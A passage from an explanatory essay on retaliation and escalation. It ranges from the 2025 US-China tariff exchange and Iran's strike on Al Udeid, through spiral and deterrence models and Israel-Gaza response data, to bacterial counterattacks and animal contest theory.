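Only the first figure in the table can be traced to the trade dispute. China's three replies each had a gain of exactly 1. This fits last-move matching, but it fits equally well with a rule of closing the gap between the two countries' tariff rates, which in Richardson's model can never produce endless growth by itself. Each new gap came from an American increase. The last American increase was smaller than the Chinese increase it answered, but the harm still rose because each increase added to the tariffs already in force.

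The equal tariff rates did unequal harm because the United States bought about three times as much from China as it sold there, so China's 34 per cent tariff covered only about a third as much trade. That may be one reason why China's response on 4 April also included export controls on seven rare earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. A study based only on tariffs would record a perfect match and miss the part of the reply that worried American manufacturers most. Dixon found similar replies that crossed from one issue to another between the United States and the Soviet Union, in research that Crescenzi and colleagues also cover.

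China stopped raising its tariffs when another increase would have done almost nothing. The exchange reached this point within ten days. At 125 per cent, most of the trade was already unprofitable, and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later compared the rates to an embargo.

### The Geneva truce

Negotiators met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May. In a joint statement on 12 May, each government agreed to remove the increases of 50 and 41 points, and to suspend 24 of the remaining 34 points for 90 days. That left a new tariff of 10 per cent on each side. The United States also kept its 20 per cent fentanyl tariff, for a total of 30 per cent.

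The agreement separated the retaliation from the dispute. The two governments cancelled the 91 points they had added in reply to earlier tariffs. The United States kept, in force or suspended, the 34 per cent it had calculated from the deficit and the 20 per cent it had attributed to fentanyl. Both sides could give up the 91 points without conceding anything about trade, since neither had wanted them for their own sake.

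The truce did not settle the original dispute, and the next round began with export controls. In late September, the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China announced much wider controls on rare earths on 9 October, and the next day Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 per cent. The tariff never took effect. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and their governments suspended the newest measures, halved the fentanyl tariff and extended the truce for a year. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind these American tariffs did not authorise them.

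### Iran's strike on Al Udeid

In June 2025, Iran helped to end an exchange with the United States by copying the last move. On 22 June, during a war between Israel and Iran, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, dropping 14 of the largest bunker-busting bombs. The next day Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Iran's Supreme National Security Council announced that Iran had fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs.

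By that count the gain was 1, but the harm was far smaller. Iran had given warning, the Americans had already moved most of their aircraft and people, and air defences stopped nearly all the missiles. One hit a dome that housed communications equipment, but nobody was hurt. Trump publicly thanked Iran for the warning, did not retaliate, and announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran within hours.

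Iran's government could point to the number of missiles to tell its public that it had answered in full, while the warning gave the United States little reason to reply. Mazarr and colleagues include casualties among the factors that make escalation more likely, because deaths create political pressure to respond. If the same 14 missiles had killed 50 Americans, matching the number of weapons would have done little to reassure anyone. Event data would probably record either attack as a missile attack in answer to an air attack, and so would miss the difference in deaths.

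Iran may also have held back out of weakness. Israel had spent ten days destroying its launchers and air defences, and Iran may have expected to lose a larger exchange. A state that holds back from fear looks the same from outside as one that wants peace, and a state can easily have both motives. The strike also settled nothing about Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

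China and Iran both said their replies exactly matched the American move, but China's reply in April was followed by further escalation and Iran's in June was not. China's tariff did continuing harm, and Trump had promised to punish it. Iran's reply was over in minutes and left the United States almost nothing to avenge.

### Why cyber attacks have rarely led to war

States also attack each other's computers, and the evidence suggests that they reply with restraint. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, found no case in which a state had answered another state's cyber attack with conventional force. The nearest exception was an Israeli air strike on a building used by hackers from Hamas, which is not a state. Israel gave a warning, and the building was empty when the bombs hit.

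Healey and Jervis usually consider themselves pessimists about cyber conflict. They argue that its effect depends on how tense relations already are, and they describe four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | When it operates | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure release | relative peace, or a shared wish to limit the conflict | a cyber attack takes the place of a more violent reply |
| Spark | growing cyber conflict over rising stakes | a cyber attack sets off a wider crisis |
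| Pull out the big guns | a serious crisis with other causes | states use cyber weapons that they had held back |
| Escalation inversion | an acute crisis in which war seems possible | each side is tempted to attack first |

The American response to Iran in June 2019 illustrates pressure release. After Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people, but allowed an operation that disrupted Iranian computer systems. Iran did not respond with violence. The cyber operation let the United States claim to have answered the last move, even though its reply had a gain well below 1.

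Several features of cyber attacks make them poor tools for escalation. Healey and Jervis cite Borghard and Lonergan, who point out that a suitable attack may not be ready when a crisis begins, that its effects are uncertain and often limited, and that using it can reveal the flaw it exploits, which the victim can then fix. Surveys by Kreps and Schneider found that Americans were much less willing to retaliate with force for a cyber attack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage. Valeriano, Jensen and Maness found that rivals mostly responded to minor incidents, with tit-for-tat replies.

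Healey and Jervis doubt that this restraint comes from the technology alone. Cyber conflict developed after the Cold War, when the major powers were avoiding armed attacks of every kind. In an acute crisis, a state that expects war may want to use a secret cyber weapon before the enemy finds and fixes the flaw it exploits. Evidence that the public would react mildly to a cyber attack might even encourage one, because the attacker could expect to go unpunished.

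In February 2022, about an hour before Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems that Ukraine relied on. The attack supports the prediction that states will use cyber weapons early in a major conflict. It doesn't show that cyber attacks turn crises into wars, because Russia had already decided to invade.

Cyber attacks have not led to conventional war, but Healey and Jervis argue that they have escalated within cyberspace. The United States' central cyber force had no staff in 1988, about 25 people in 1998, more than 900 by 2011 and at least 6,200 by 2018. The attacks also grew, from small-scale spying to attacks on power grids and elections. Healey and Jervis acknowledge that part of this growth must reflect the spread of computers, but they argue that states also took greater risks with old methods. Campaign emails had been stolen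 before 2016, but Russia's use of them to influence an American election was new.

Few of these attacks could be shown to be replies to earlier ones. The analyst Martin Libicki counts a series of cyber attacks as escalation only if one attack responds to another. Healey and Jervis drop that requirement with good reason. Because of secrecy, hardly anyone knows both what a country has suffered and what it has done. According to American intelligence agencies, Russia interfered in the 2016 election partly because President Vladimir Putin believed the United States was behind the Panama Papers, a leak of embarrassing financial records. An observer unaware of that belief would have seen the interference as unprovoked.

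But dropping the requirement raises Smith's objection to Richardson's model, that each side may be expanding for its own reasons. The staff figures don't show how much of the growth was a response to the other side's last move.

### Disputes that leave no record

Most provocations probably don't escalate, and those that don't seldom enter a dataset. Suppose border guards around the world fire across frontiers 1,000 times. Governments ignore 900 of the incidents and answer 100, and 20 of those exchanges become crises. A researcher who studies only the 100 exchanges will find that 20% escalated, although only 2% of all the incidents did. One who studies only the 20 crises can't calculate either figure.

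Beardsley and colleagues note that when a crisis begins, ordinary deterrence has already failed. The challenger knew how strong its opponent was and went ahead anyway. Crisis data therefore mostly omit states strong enough to deter a challenge, so military power can seem less useful than it is.

Iakhnis and James (2019), in *Near crises in world politics*, try to recover some of the missing cases with a dataset of disputes that stopped short of a full crisis. Comparing them with crises could show why some disputes escalated further than others. But the dataset still includes only confrontations serious enough for someone to have written about them.

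Studies of crises leave out disputes that never became crises, which could also help explain the conflicting results on low stakes. Governments let most minor disputes drop, so the few that become crises are likely to involve a leader who wanted a fight, feared looking weak or faced trouble at home. Wilkenfeld did find more violence than expected in countries with worsening social and political conditions. Violent replies over trivial issues may therefore reflect which trivial disputes become crises more than how states usually treat such disputes.

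## Does hitting back deter the next attack or provoke it?

A government that has just been attacked has to guess whether retaliating will prevent the next attack or provoke it. In the 1970s the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two models that predict opposite outcomes. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) links each model to a world war.

In the *spiral model*, usually illustrated by 1914, both sides want only security, but each takes the other's defences for preparations to attack. Threats make matters worse by confirming that fear. In the *deterrence model*, usually illustrated by Hitler in the 1930s, one side wants more than it has and doubts that the other will fight. Concessions make matters worse because they look like weakness. Jervis warns that neither example fits its model closely. Hitler would have gone to war even if he had judged his opponents correctly, and Germany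 probably would have in 1914 even if it had known that Britain would join France and Russia.

The spiral model and the deterrence model both explain war as the result of a mistake about how the other side will react. An MIT course handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, describes a state in a spiral that punishes its opponent, sees the opponent's behaviour get worse, and concludes that the punishment was too mild. In the deterrence model, a state wrongly expects concessions to satisfy its opponent, and the opponent then wrongly ignores the state's later, genuine warnings.

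Jervis argues that defenders of the two models mostly disagree about what a particular opponent wants, so the same person can consistently recommend concessions to one country and threats to another.

### The security dilemma

The spiral model rests on the *security dilemma*. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines this as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect the people inside without threatening the neighbours. But Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and any navy able to do that could also seize German trade and colonies. When Germany built a fleet, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin.

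Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, model the dilemma as a game in which two players each choose a peaceful or an aggressive action. A normal player gets 1 if both are peaceful and 0 if both attack. A normal player who attacks a peaceful opponent gets *g*, which is less than 1, and one who stays peaceful and is attacked loses *l*. Normal players therefore prefer peace if they are sure their opponent will be peaceful. But each opponent has probability *μ* of being a bad type that always attacks.

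If normal opponents stay peaceful, a normal player gets (1 − *μ*) − *μl* from peace and (1 − *μ*)*g* from attacking. Peace is at least as good as attacking only if *μ* is at most (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *l*).

| Gain from attacking first (*g*) | Loss from being caught out (*l*) | Highest fear at which peace is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 5% |

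In the last row, two normal players must fight if each thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that the other is a bad type. Below that level, peace is possible but not certain, because a player who expects an attack for any reason will still attack.

Jervis thinks the most important of these quantities is how much a state would lose if another exploited its restraint. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch disturbances on the Continent calmly because it would have time to stop an aggressor who had shown his intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and might not survive if it waited, so it claimed a right to intervene in other countries' affairs, which protected it by threatening its neighbours.

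### Why the same record can fit both models

In 1950, American troops in Korea advanced towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. Secretary of State Dean Acheson believed China understood that it was in no danger. When China attacked, American leaders took this as proof of unremitting hostility. The same events fit both the spiral model, in which China was frightened and defending its border, and the deterrence model, in which China was an aggressor that had not taken American power seriously enough.

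A record of rising threats does not by itself show whether retaliation caused a war. Jervis points to the United States and Japan, whose exchanges grew steadily harsher through the 1930s and ended with the American oil embargo and Pearl Harbor. The escalation mostly revealed an existing conflict, since Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its domination of China, and the United States would rather go to war than accept it. Historians disagree in the same way about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet held that Britain and France had turned an insignificant quarrel into a war neither wanted, while Geoffrey Blainey replied that they had been competing for control of North America from the start.

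Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, adds that even true spirals have different causes. Some states knowingly threaten others because they see no other way to be safe. Some believe that threats generally make others give in. Others, like the Americans near the Yalu, don't realise that they are threatening anybody. Better information could correct the second and third kinds but not the first, which involves no mistake.

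Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful assume everyone else knows it too. They also notice an invasion or a new missile more than a quiet withdrawal, such as the Soviet withdrawal from Finland after the Second World War. But Jervis acknowledges that scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful relationships, so nobody knows how accurately states at peace see each other.

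### Signals of intent

The political scientist Charles Glaser distinguished between whether a state wants more than security and whether it feels secure, which the original models don't separate. The spiral model assumes that the opponent is afraid and doesn't want to expand, while the deterrence model assumes that it feels secure and does want to expand. But a state can want to expand and also be afraid, in which case a threat may discourage it from expanding but make it more afraid.

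Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, built a mathematical model with similar types of states and showed that suspicion can grow without any psychological bias. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20 per cent of states are greedy, 40 per cent want security but fear their neighbours, and 40 per cent want security and trust them. If greedy and fearful states build weapons and trusting ones do not, a third of the builders are greedy. A neighbour that sees a state build up its weapons should raise its estimate of the chance that the state is greedy from 20 to 33 per cent, although most builders are only afraid. If it sees no build-up, it can lower the estimate to zero.

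Restraint reassures others only when it is too risky for an aggressor but not for a peaceful state. An aggressor would willingly make a concession of no military value, so such a concession persuades nobody, and even a peaceful state would refuse to make a very dangerous one. Suppose a peaceful state values trust at 10 and an aggressor values catching its rival off guard at 4. Both would make a concession if it meant a loss of 2, and neither would if it meant a loss of 12, but only the peaceful state would accept a loss of 6. In laboratory tests of Kydd's model, Yoder and Haynes (2020) found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

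Kydd expects weak states, and states that would lose a lot from an arms race or war, to be especially likely to hold back as a signal of peaceful intent. This seems to conflict with the finding by Beardsley and colleagues that non-violent replies work best for states whose strength is already obvious. Both could be right, since the states with the most reason to signal peace may be the ones whose restraint others are most likely to read as fear.

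Kydd later concluded that only a small share of conflicts should be between two states that want only security, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky object that this may not hold when the same states meet repeatedly. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 opponents are aggressors, and observers misread a peaceful move as an attack 1 per cent of the time. In a single round, 9 of the 900 peaceful opponents seem to attack, so 8 per cent of the 109 apparent attackers are peaceful. Over 100 rounds, about 570 of the 900 will seem to attack at least once. If every such mistake started a lasting conflict, 85 per cent of the conflicts would be between peaceful parties. That is an upper limit, because after a long peace both sides have good reason to overlook one bad sign.

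A provocation is harder to overlook when neither side knows how the other interpreted events. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, most Americans regarded the trip as consistent with existing policy, while China regarded it as a major escalation. A government that does not realise it has alarmed its rival will see the response as unprovoked.

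James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that fear and greed do not fully explain why rational governments fight. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the first would win a war with 60 per cent probability, and each would lose 10 by fighting. On average, war would leave the first state with 50 and the second with 30. Any deal that gives the first between 50 and 70 and the second the rest is better for both. Fearon gave two main reasons they might miss such a deal. Each has private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate it, and neither can be sure the other will keep the bargain once the balance of power shifts. A state may therefore hit back, despite the losses, to show strength that its rival would not believe from words alone.

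### Small replies to small attacks

A reply can deter an attack only if the attacker expects it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that nobody believes a threat to start a major war over a minor provocation. But a state that divides the threat into small steps can carry out the first few to show that it will carry out the rest.

In *Escalating games*, Dubovik and Parakhonyak (2018) show how deterrence can fail. In their example, each side gets 0 from peace. A full attack on a peaceful opponent gains the attacker 2 once, but each side then loses 3 in every later round of full conflict. They add a small attack, which gains the attacker 1 once, and a small conflict, in which each side loses 1 a round. Whether peace holds depends on how much the players value the next round relative to the present one.

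| Attack | Reply | Weight on the next round needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Full | full conflict | 0.40 |
| Small | full conflict | 0.25 |
| Small | small conflict | 0.50 |

Players with a weight of 0.45 would keep the peace if they could only launch a full attack. If they can also launch a small attack, and the victim can only match it, the small attack becomes worthwhile. Escalating from small to full conflict is then worthwhile too, so the players end up in a full war that neither would have started directly.

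Dubovik and Parakhonyak prove that for any level of patience, there is a game with enough intermediate steps to end in full conflict if players only match each other's moves. But they chose the payoffs to produce this result, and their players never step back down, so the proof doesn't show that matching usually fails. Adding steps does no harm if the payoffs rise evenly from one step to the next.

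Whether retaliation deters also depends on what it is proportional to. In earlier work by Friedman and Samuelson, small punishments preserved cooperation among patient players because each punishment was proportional to the offender's gain. Dubovik and Parakhonyak's players instead match the size of the offender's move. A small move can bring a large profit, and a reply of the same size then leaves most of that profit in place.

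In the model in *Explaining Limited Conflicts* (Kilgour and Zagare, 2007), a defender who is challenged can concede, reply in kind or escalate. If both sides know each other's preferences, a challenger willing to fight an all-out war holds back only when the defender would carry out both its threat to reply in kind and its threat to escalate. A defender that can threaten only massive retaliation invites small attacks. Limited fighting occurs when the challenger expects a concession, meets a reply in kind instead, and stops because it expects the defender to match anything heavier. Kilgour and Zagare see this pattern in the Cuban missile crisis and the Gulf War of 1991. They criticise spiral theorists for treating escalation as automatic, although their own model assumes a clear line that both sides recognise, which real disputants often lack.

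### Israeli and Palestinian violence

The Israeli-Palestinian conflict has produced more data on retaliation than most conflicts, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the data. In 2008 Jaeger and Paserman used daily deaths in the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, to predict each side's violence from both sides' violence on earlier days. They found that Israel responded predictably to Palestinian attacks, but they found no clear sign that Palestinians responded to Israeli ones.

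In 2010 Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher also counted acts that often kill nobody, such as rocket fire from Gaza. With these included, they found that Palestinians did respond to Israeli military action, and concluded that it led to escalation instead of reducing Palestinians' ability to attack. Golan and Rosenblatt replied in 2011 that the estimated responses could be misleading and depended on how many past days the equations included. In 2017 Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock dropped the assumption that responses are linear, and again found that each side reacted to the other.

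In *Deterrence Through Response Curves*, Berman, Khadka and colleagues (2024) suspect that daily data make replies seem to last longer than they do. They used United Nations security reports on Gaza from June 2007 to December 2017, which give the time of each attack to within five minutes. They grouped consecutive attacks by one side into a single action, and counted an episode as over after 48 hours without attacks. This gave 1,168 episodes, half of which lasted less than five hours. The median pause between episodes was about five days.

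They measured the damage each side inflicted by counting a death as 1 and an injury as 0.2, then scoring each weapon by its average toll. An air strike counted as 0.217 and an ordinary rocket as 0.013. They then estimated how the damage a side inflicted in each action depended on the damage it had just suffered.

In the conflict between Israel and Gaza, both sides hit harder after suffering more damage, but the exchanges died down. In the simplest estimate, each extra unit of damage to Israel led to 5.42 extra units of damage to Gaza, and each extra unit to Gaza led to 0.028 extra units to Israel. The product of these two numbers is about 0.15, far below 1, the level at which exchanges start to escalate. On both sides, each extra unit of damage also led to a smaller extra response as the damage rose.

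The violence did not fall to zero, because each side also attacked when it had suffered no recent damage. These attacks kept the exchange going, as grievances do in Richardson's model. The same simple estimates imply that the two sides' reactions to each other raised the damage by half to three-quarters above what they would have inflicted anyway.

Berman and colleagues also found that both sides responded to more than the last move. Israel responded to the second most recent Gazan action about a quarter to a third as strongly as to the most recent one. Gazan militants responded about equally to Israel's last two actions. Berman and colleagues still consider the last move a good enough guide to the general level of violence.

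After three major Israeli operations, in 2008–09, 2012 and 2014, Gazan militants inflicted less damage in response to a given attack. The decline was statistically significant after the second and third operations. Berman and colleagues attribute it to *deterrence by denial*, in which one side destroys the other's means of attack. If this is right, militants held back because they had fewer weapons, and the decline is little evidence of whether they feared punishment. The Iron Dome missile defence system did not produce a similar decline.

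Berman and colleagues left the operations out of their estimates because they treated them as planned campaigns, not replies. But violence was extremely high just before the operations as well as during them. If earlier exchanges helped cause the operations, leaving them out removes the worst escalations from a test of whether exchanges escalate. The study's ten years of stable responses also gave no warning of the attack that Hamas, which governed Gaza, launched on Israel in October 2023. Berman and colleagues suggest that Hamas had hidden its changed view of the costs and benefits for two years, which would mean that an opponent can look deterred while it prepares a large attack.

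### Experiments on aggression

Laboratory studies tend to find that aggression deters attacks, while surveys of real life find that aggressive people suffer more of them. Benard, Berg and Mize, in *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, proposed that the difference depends on how easily the victim can become more dangerous. They recount a dispute in Corsica in the 1850s in which a small man threatened a larger one with a rock and then a knife. The larger man took both from him, and the small man left, borrowed a rifle, and returned to shoot him.

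They tested the idea on 211 students, 19 of whom they excluded for suspecting a trick. In each round, a student competed for 50 points against a partner secretly simulated by a computer. If only one player challenged, that player got all 50, and if neither did, each got 15. If both challenged, the winner got 50 and the loser lost 100. Equally strong players had an even chance of winning, but a student could pay to become stronger for that round, and a stronger player had a 75 per cent chance of beating a weaker one.

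| Cost of becoming stronger | Challenged a partner who had held back last time | Challenged a partner who had challenged last time |
|---|---|---|
| 75 points | 58% | 46% |
| 25 points (second experiment) | 60% | 55% |
| 10 points | 85% | 70% |

The gap at 25 points was not statistically significant, and the first experiment found none at that price either. Aggression deterred challenges when strength was expensive and when it was cheap, but made no clear difference in between. It did not increase challenges at any price, although Benard and colleagues had expected victims to retaliate when strength was cheap. The large gap at 10 points arose mainly because students became much more willing to attack partners who had been peaceful.

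Even so, the students fought aggressive partners more than the points justified. Against a partner certain to challenge, a fight between equals loses 25 points on average, while holding back loses nothing. A stronger player gains 12.5 points on average, before subtracting the points spent on the extra strength. Fighting therefore yields a net gain only when extra strength is at its lowest price and the partner has not bought it too. Nobody in the experiment had been insulted or injured, so it probably understates the urge to retaliate outside the laboratory.

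### When each model predicts better

The MIT handout lists conditions that should determine whether firmness or concession works. These conditions come from reasoning about past cases, not from a statistical test.

| Condition | Concession is safer | Firmness is safer |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's aims | wants security, or does not see itself as an aggressor | wants more than it admits, and knows it |
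| Opponent's demand | is legitimate, or the opponent believes it is | is illegitimate, and the opponent knows it |
| Opponent's strength | weak, so it is less likely to think its threats worked | strong, so it may conclude that threats work |
| What it would receive | nothing that helps it take more | land or resources that help it take more |

When a first strike could be fatal, the spiral model should also predict better, because neither side can wait to learn what the other wants. The deterrence model works only if the defender would really retaliate and the attacker would lose more from the reply than it gained from the attack. The Gaza data show that two sides can punish each other reliably for ten years and prevent larger exchanges without preventing small ones.

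Several of these conditions concern what the opponent believes about itself, which a government can rarely observe. Jervis therefore advises governments to choose a policy that will not fail disastrously if they have misjudged the opponent. Such a policy would combine a visible readiness to fight with promises and a real willingness to consider the opponent's interests.

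## Do the same spirals appear in ecological conflict?

The spiral and deterrence models depend on what each side believes about the other, but some organisms retaliate without having any beliefs. Ecological conflict includes both fights between organisms and human fights over living resources such as fish, pasture and livestock. These two kinds of conflict have different causes, so evidence about one is a poor guide to the other.

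### Bacteria that fire back

Many bacteria carry a weapon called the type VI secretion system, which resembles the tail of a virus. A sheath inside the cell contracts and drives a poisoned needle into a neighbour. *Vibrio cholerae*, which causes cholera, fires constantly and in random directions. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which often infects people with weak immune systems, mostly waits until a neighbour's needle hits it, then fires back from the spot where it was hit.

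Marek Basler, Brian Ho and John Mekalanos demonstrated this in 2013, and *Characterization of the Antibacterial Activity of the Type VI Secretion System* (Ho, 2014) gives a full account. They grew *P. aeruginosa* alongside *V. cholerae* that either had or lacked a working weapon. About 100 times fewer armed cells survived than unarmed ones. They also put armed and unarmed *V. cholerae* in the same mixture, and the counterattack largely spared the unarmed cells. Under the microscope, 1,010 armed cells had become round, a sign of toxin damage, compared with 30 unarmed ones.

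Proteins in the cell's outer layers detect the stab and start a chain of chemical signals that assembles the weapon at that point. When the researchers deleted the gene for one of these proteins, the cells kept firing but no longer aimed at their attackers. Deleting a different gene produced cells that fired more often, always in one direction, and harmed armed and unarmed *V. cholerae* equally, so armed cells are not simply more fragile. An antibiotic that disrupts the membrane also triggers the weapon, as does a neighbour that attaches itself to pass on DNA. The bacterium responds without intention to a disturbed membrane, whatever the cause.

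Such a cell would do poorly if it matched each attack exactly, according to Smith, Brodmann and colleagues (2020) in *The evolution of tit-for-tat in bacteria via the type VI secretion system*. In their computer model, bacteria that returned one shot per hit usually lost to bacteria that fired at random, because a retaliator has always taken a hit before it fires. Bacteria that returned two shots won at every firing rate and cell density tested. If two hits kill a cell, a retaliator that answers the first hit with two well-aimed shots can kill its attacker before the second arrives. This advantage disappeared when a single hit was fatal. Retaliators also needed to aim, because those that fired back in random directions lost unless firing used a lot of the cell's resources.

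Smith and colleagues then counted the shots from real *P. aeruginosa* cells next to *V. cholerae*. At 500 firing sites, the cells fired between one and six times in five minutes, averaging 1.99. The *V. cholerae* cells never fired twice from the same site in that time, so the gain was probably about 2. Some replies may have continued after the five minutes ended.

A gain of 2 doesn't produce a spiral here because *V. cholerae* fires at random, whether or not it has been hit. Its gain is roughly zero, so the product of the two gains is too. Two *P. aeruginosa* cells are a better test because both can retaliate, and neighbouring cells do fire at each other repeatedly. These duels are harmless because the cells are immune to each other's toxins.

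George, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Initiation of H1-T6SS dueling between Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, traced most duels to a second needle weapon that the species fires without provocation. Disabling it cut the share of cells using the retaliatory weapon from about 15 to 5 per cent. If each counterattack reliably provoked two more, a few stray shots should have kept the whole colony firing even without the second weapon. In a mixture of two mutants, only about 1 per cent of counterattacks were replies to another counterattack, but that figure is less informative because most of the shots went towards cells that lacked the retaliatory weapon.

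In *P. aeruginosa*, the last attack triggers the reply and determines where it goes. The evidence is unusually strong because researchers can remove either the attack or the sensor and see what changes.

### Strains that provoke a stronger reply

Some *Escherichia coli* strains release toxins called colicins, and certain colicins make a rival strain produce more of its own toxin. Gonzalez, Sabnis and colleagues, in *Costs and benefits of provocation in bacterial warfare*, found that provoking a single rival this way usually harms the provoking strain, because the rival counterattacks much more strongly. An earlier study, *The Weak Shall Inherit* (2013), found a similar result when strains whose toxins strongly provoked others met a strain whose toxin did so only weakly. The weak provoker stopped growing for more than six hours, but then recovered and won. The proposed explanation is that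 it increased its toxin production in response to the attack, while its opponents kept theirs at the normal low level.

When three or more toxin-producing strains compete, one can benefit from provoking its rivals, because they poison each other and it takes over the space they leave. Dunning's *Bacteria can 'divide and conquer' to vanquish their enemies* describes colonies in which the rivals grew closer to each other than to the provoker, so they suffered most from the extra toxin. Resistance to the rivals' toxins also protected the provoker. Low doses of antibiotics could have an effect similar to provocation, and Gonzalez and colleagues suggest using them to set harmful bacteria against each other.

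These strains also reply to the latest attack, but their reply spreads through the surroundings and hits any cells nearby, whereas *P. aeruginosa* aims at its attacker. Neither kind of reply seems to make cooperation worthwhile, as tit for tat does. In a model from *The evolution of strategy in bacterial warfare* (2021), producing more toxin in response to a competitor's toxin was highly successful, but as a way to attack efficiently rather than to keep the peace.

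### Why evenly matched animals fight longer

Biologists once explained restraint in animal fights by the threat of retaliation. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a "retaliator" strategy, in which an animal starts with harmless displays and fights dangerously only if its opponent does. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, trace the idea to Cold War theories of deterrence, a subject on which Price had a book contract. They conclude that later work has replaced this explanation, and that whether animals fight dangerously depends mainly on how much a win is worth compared with what they could still gain by surviving.

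The simplest model of animal conflict is the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals dispute a prize that would raise the winner's fitness by *V*, and if they fight, the loser suffers an injury that lowers its fitness by *C*. If both fight, each gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. If only one fights, it takes the prize, and if neither does, each gets *V*/2 on average. If *V* exceeds *C*, fighting is always better. Otherwise, animals should evolve to fight with probability *V*/*C*, so a prize of 10 and an injury of 40 would lead to fighting a quarter of the time.

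The value of what animals are competing for seems to affect how hard they fight. Only one newly emerged honeybee queen can inherit a colony, so the queens fight to the death. Male fig wasps injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge from each fig. Value also affects how long animals persist in contests that rarely cause injury. A male speckled wood butterfly competes longer for a sunlit patch if he has recently met females near it.

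In the *sequential assessment model*, which Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar introduced in 1983, each exchange in a contest gives both animals a noisy indication of which is stronger. An animal gives up once it is sure enough that it is the weaker one. The average of *n* noisy measurements has an error proportional to 1/√*n*, so an animal needs four times as many exchanges to detect a difference in strength half as large with the same confidence.

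Suppose two stags misjudge the difference in their strength by 20 units after a single exchange, and the weaker one gives up when the estimated difference is twice the remaining error. It will typically give up after 4 exchanges if its rival is 20 units stronger, after 16 if the difference is 10, and after 64 if it is 5. In the full model, animals also weigh the value of the prize and the drawbacks of continuing, so they may stop sooner or persist longer.

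Fights escalate in steps because displays that take little effort or risk reveal less than those that take more. Red deer stags roar first, then walk side by side, and lock antlers only if neither has withdrawn. *Weight asymmetry and sequential assessment in convict cichlid contests* tested the model on pairs of fish in which the larger weighed between 1.02 and 4.86 times as much as the smaller. The fish displayed side-on, then bit, then wrestled with their mouths, then circled, though these steps overlapped somewhat. Pairs closely matched in weight fought longer.

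The evidence from pigs is weaker. In *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies*, about three-quarters of mismatched pairs settled their second contest without a fight, compared with about half of matched pairs. This difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09), and the two groups barely differed in their first contests.

In this model, two stags move from roaring to the riskier test of fighting with their antlers because roaring didn't show which is stronger. Neither is answering the other's last move, although the change would look like a spiral to an observer.

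### Animals may track only their own costs

A rival view is that an animal knows nothing about its opponent and simply stops when its own costs reach a limit. The costs might come only from its own effort, as in the *energetic war of attrition*, or also from injuries, as in the *cumulative assessment model*. Briffa and Elwood (2009), in *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests*, compare what the models predict:

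| Model | What makes the loser give up | Fight with a stronger loser | Fight with a stronger winner | Intensity within one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential assessment | estimate that the rival is stronger | longer | shorter | constant |
| Energetic war of attrition | own effort | longer | longer | can rise or fall |
| Cumulative assessment | own effort and injuries | longer | shorter | can rise or fall |

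In the energetic war of attrition, the winner's strength matters only indirectly, because a strong loser must have had an even stronger opponent. Closely matched animals should fight longer under all three models, so the cichlid result on duration can't show which is right. Duration also can't separate the first model from the third, because a stronger winner could end a fight sooner either by looking stronger or by hurting the loser more, so researchers also have to watch how the fighting changes. Fallow deer, for example, clash less often as a fight goes on, which is more consistent with tracking costs than with assessing the opponent.

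Prenter, Elwood and Taylor found that fights between *Gammarus pulex*, a small crustacean, lasted longer when the loser was heavier, while the winner's weight made no difference (*Self-assessment by males during energetically costly contests over precopula females in amphipods*). *All by myself* (Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto, 2019) combined studies of many species and found the same pattern. Among closely matched rivals, stronger pairs also fought longer. According to *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics*, animals that judge only their relative strength should not show this second pattern.

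Most of the evidence on how long fights last therefore supports models in which animals track how much a fight is wearing them down. But Pinto and colleagues found that animals often fought in ways that conflicted with those models' assumptions. *Further mismeasures of animal contests* (2019) argues that individuals of one species can use different methods of assessment, and that one animal can change method during a fight.

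If animals do keep a running total of their losses in a fight, that total eventually makes them leave, whereas Ada and Ben hit back harder as they added up old injuries. How much an animal will lose before leaving depends partly on the value of the prize. Most studies measure how long fights last, not how each move depends on the one before, so this evidence doesn't show what determines the strength of each blow.

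### The Cod Wars

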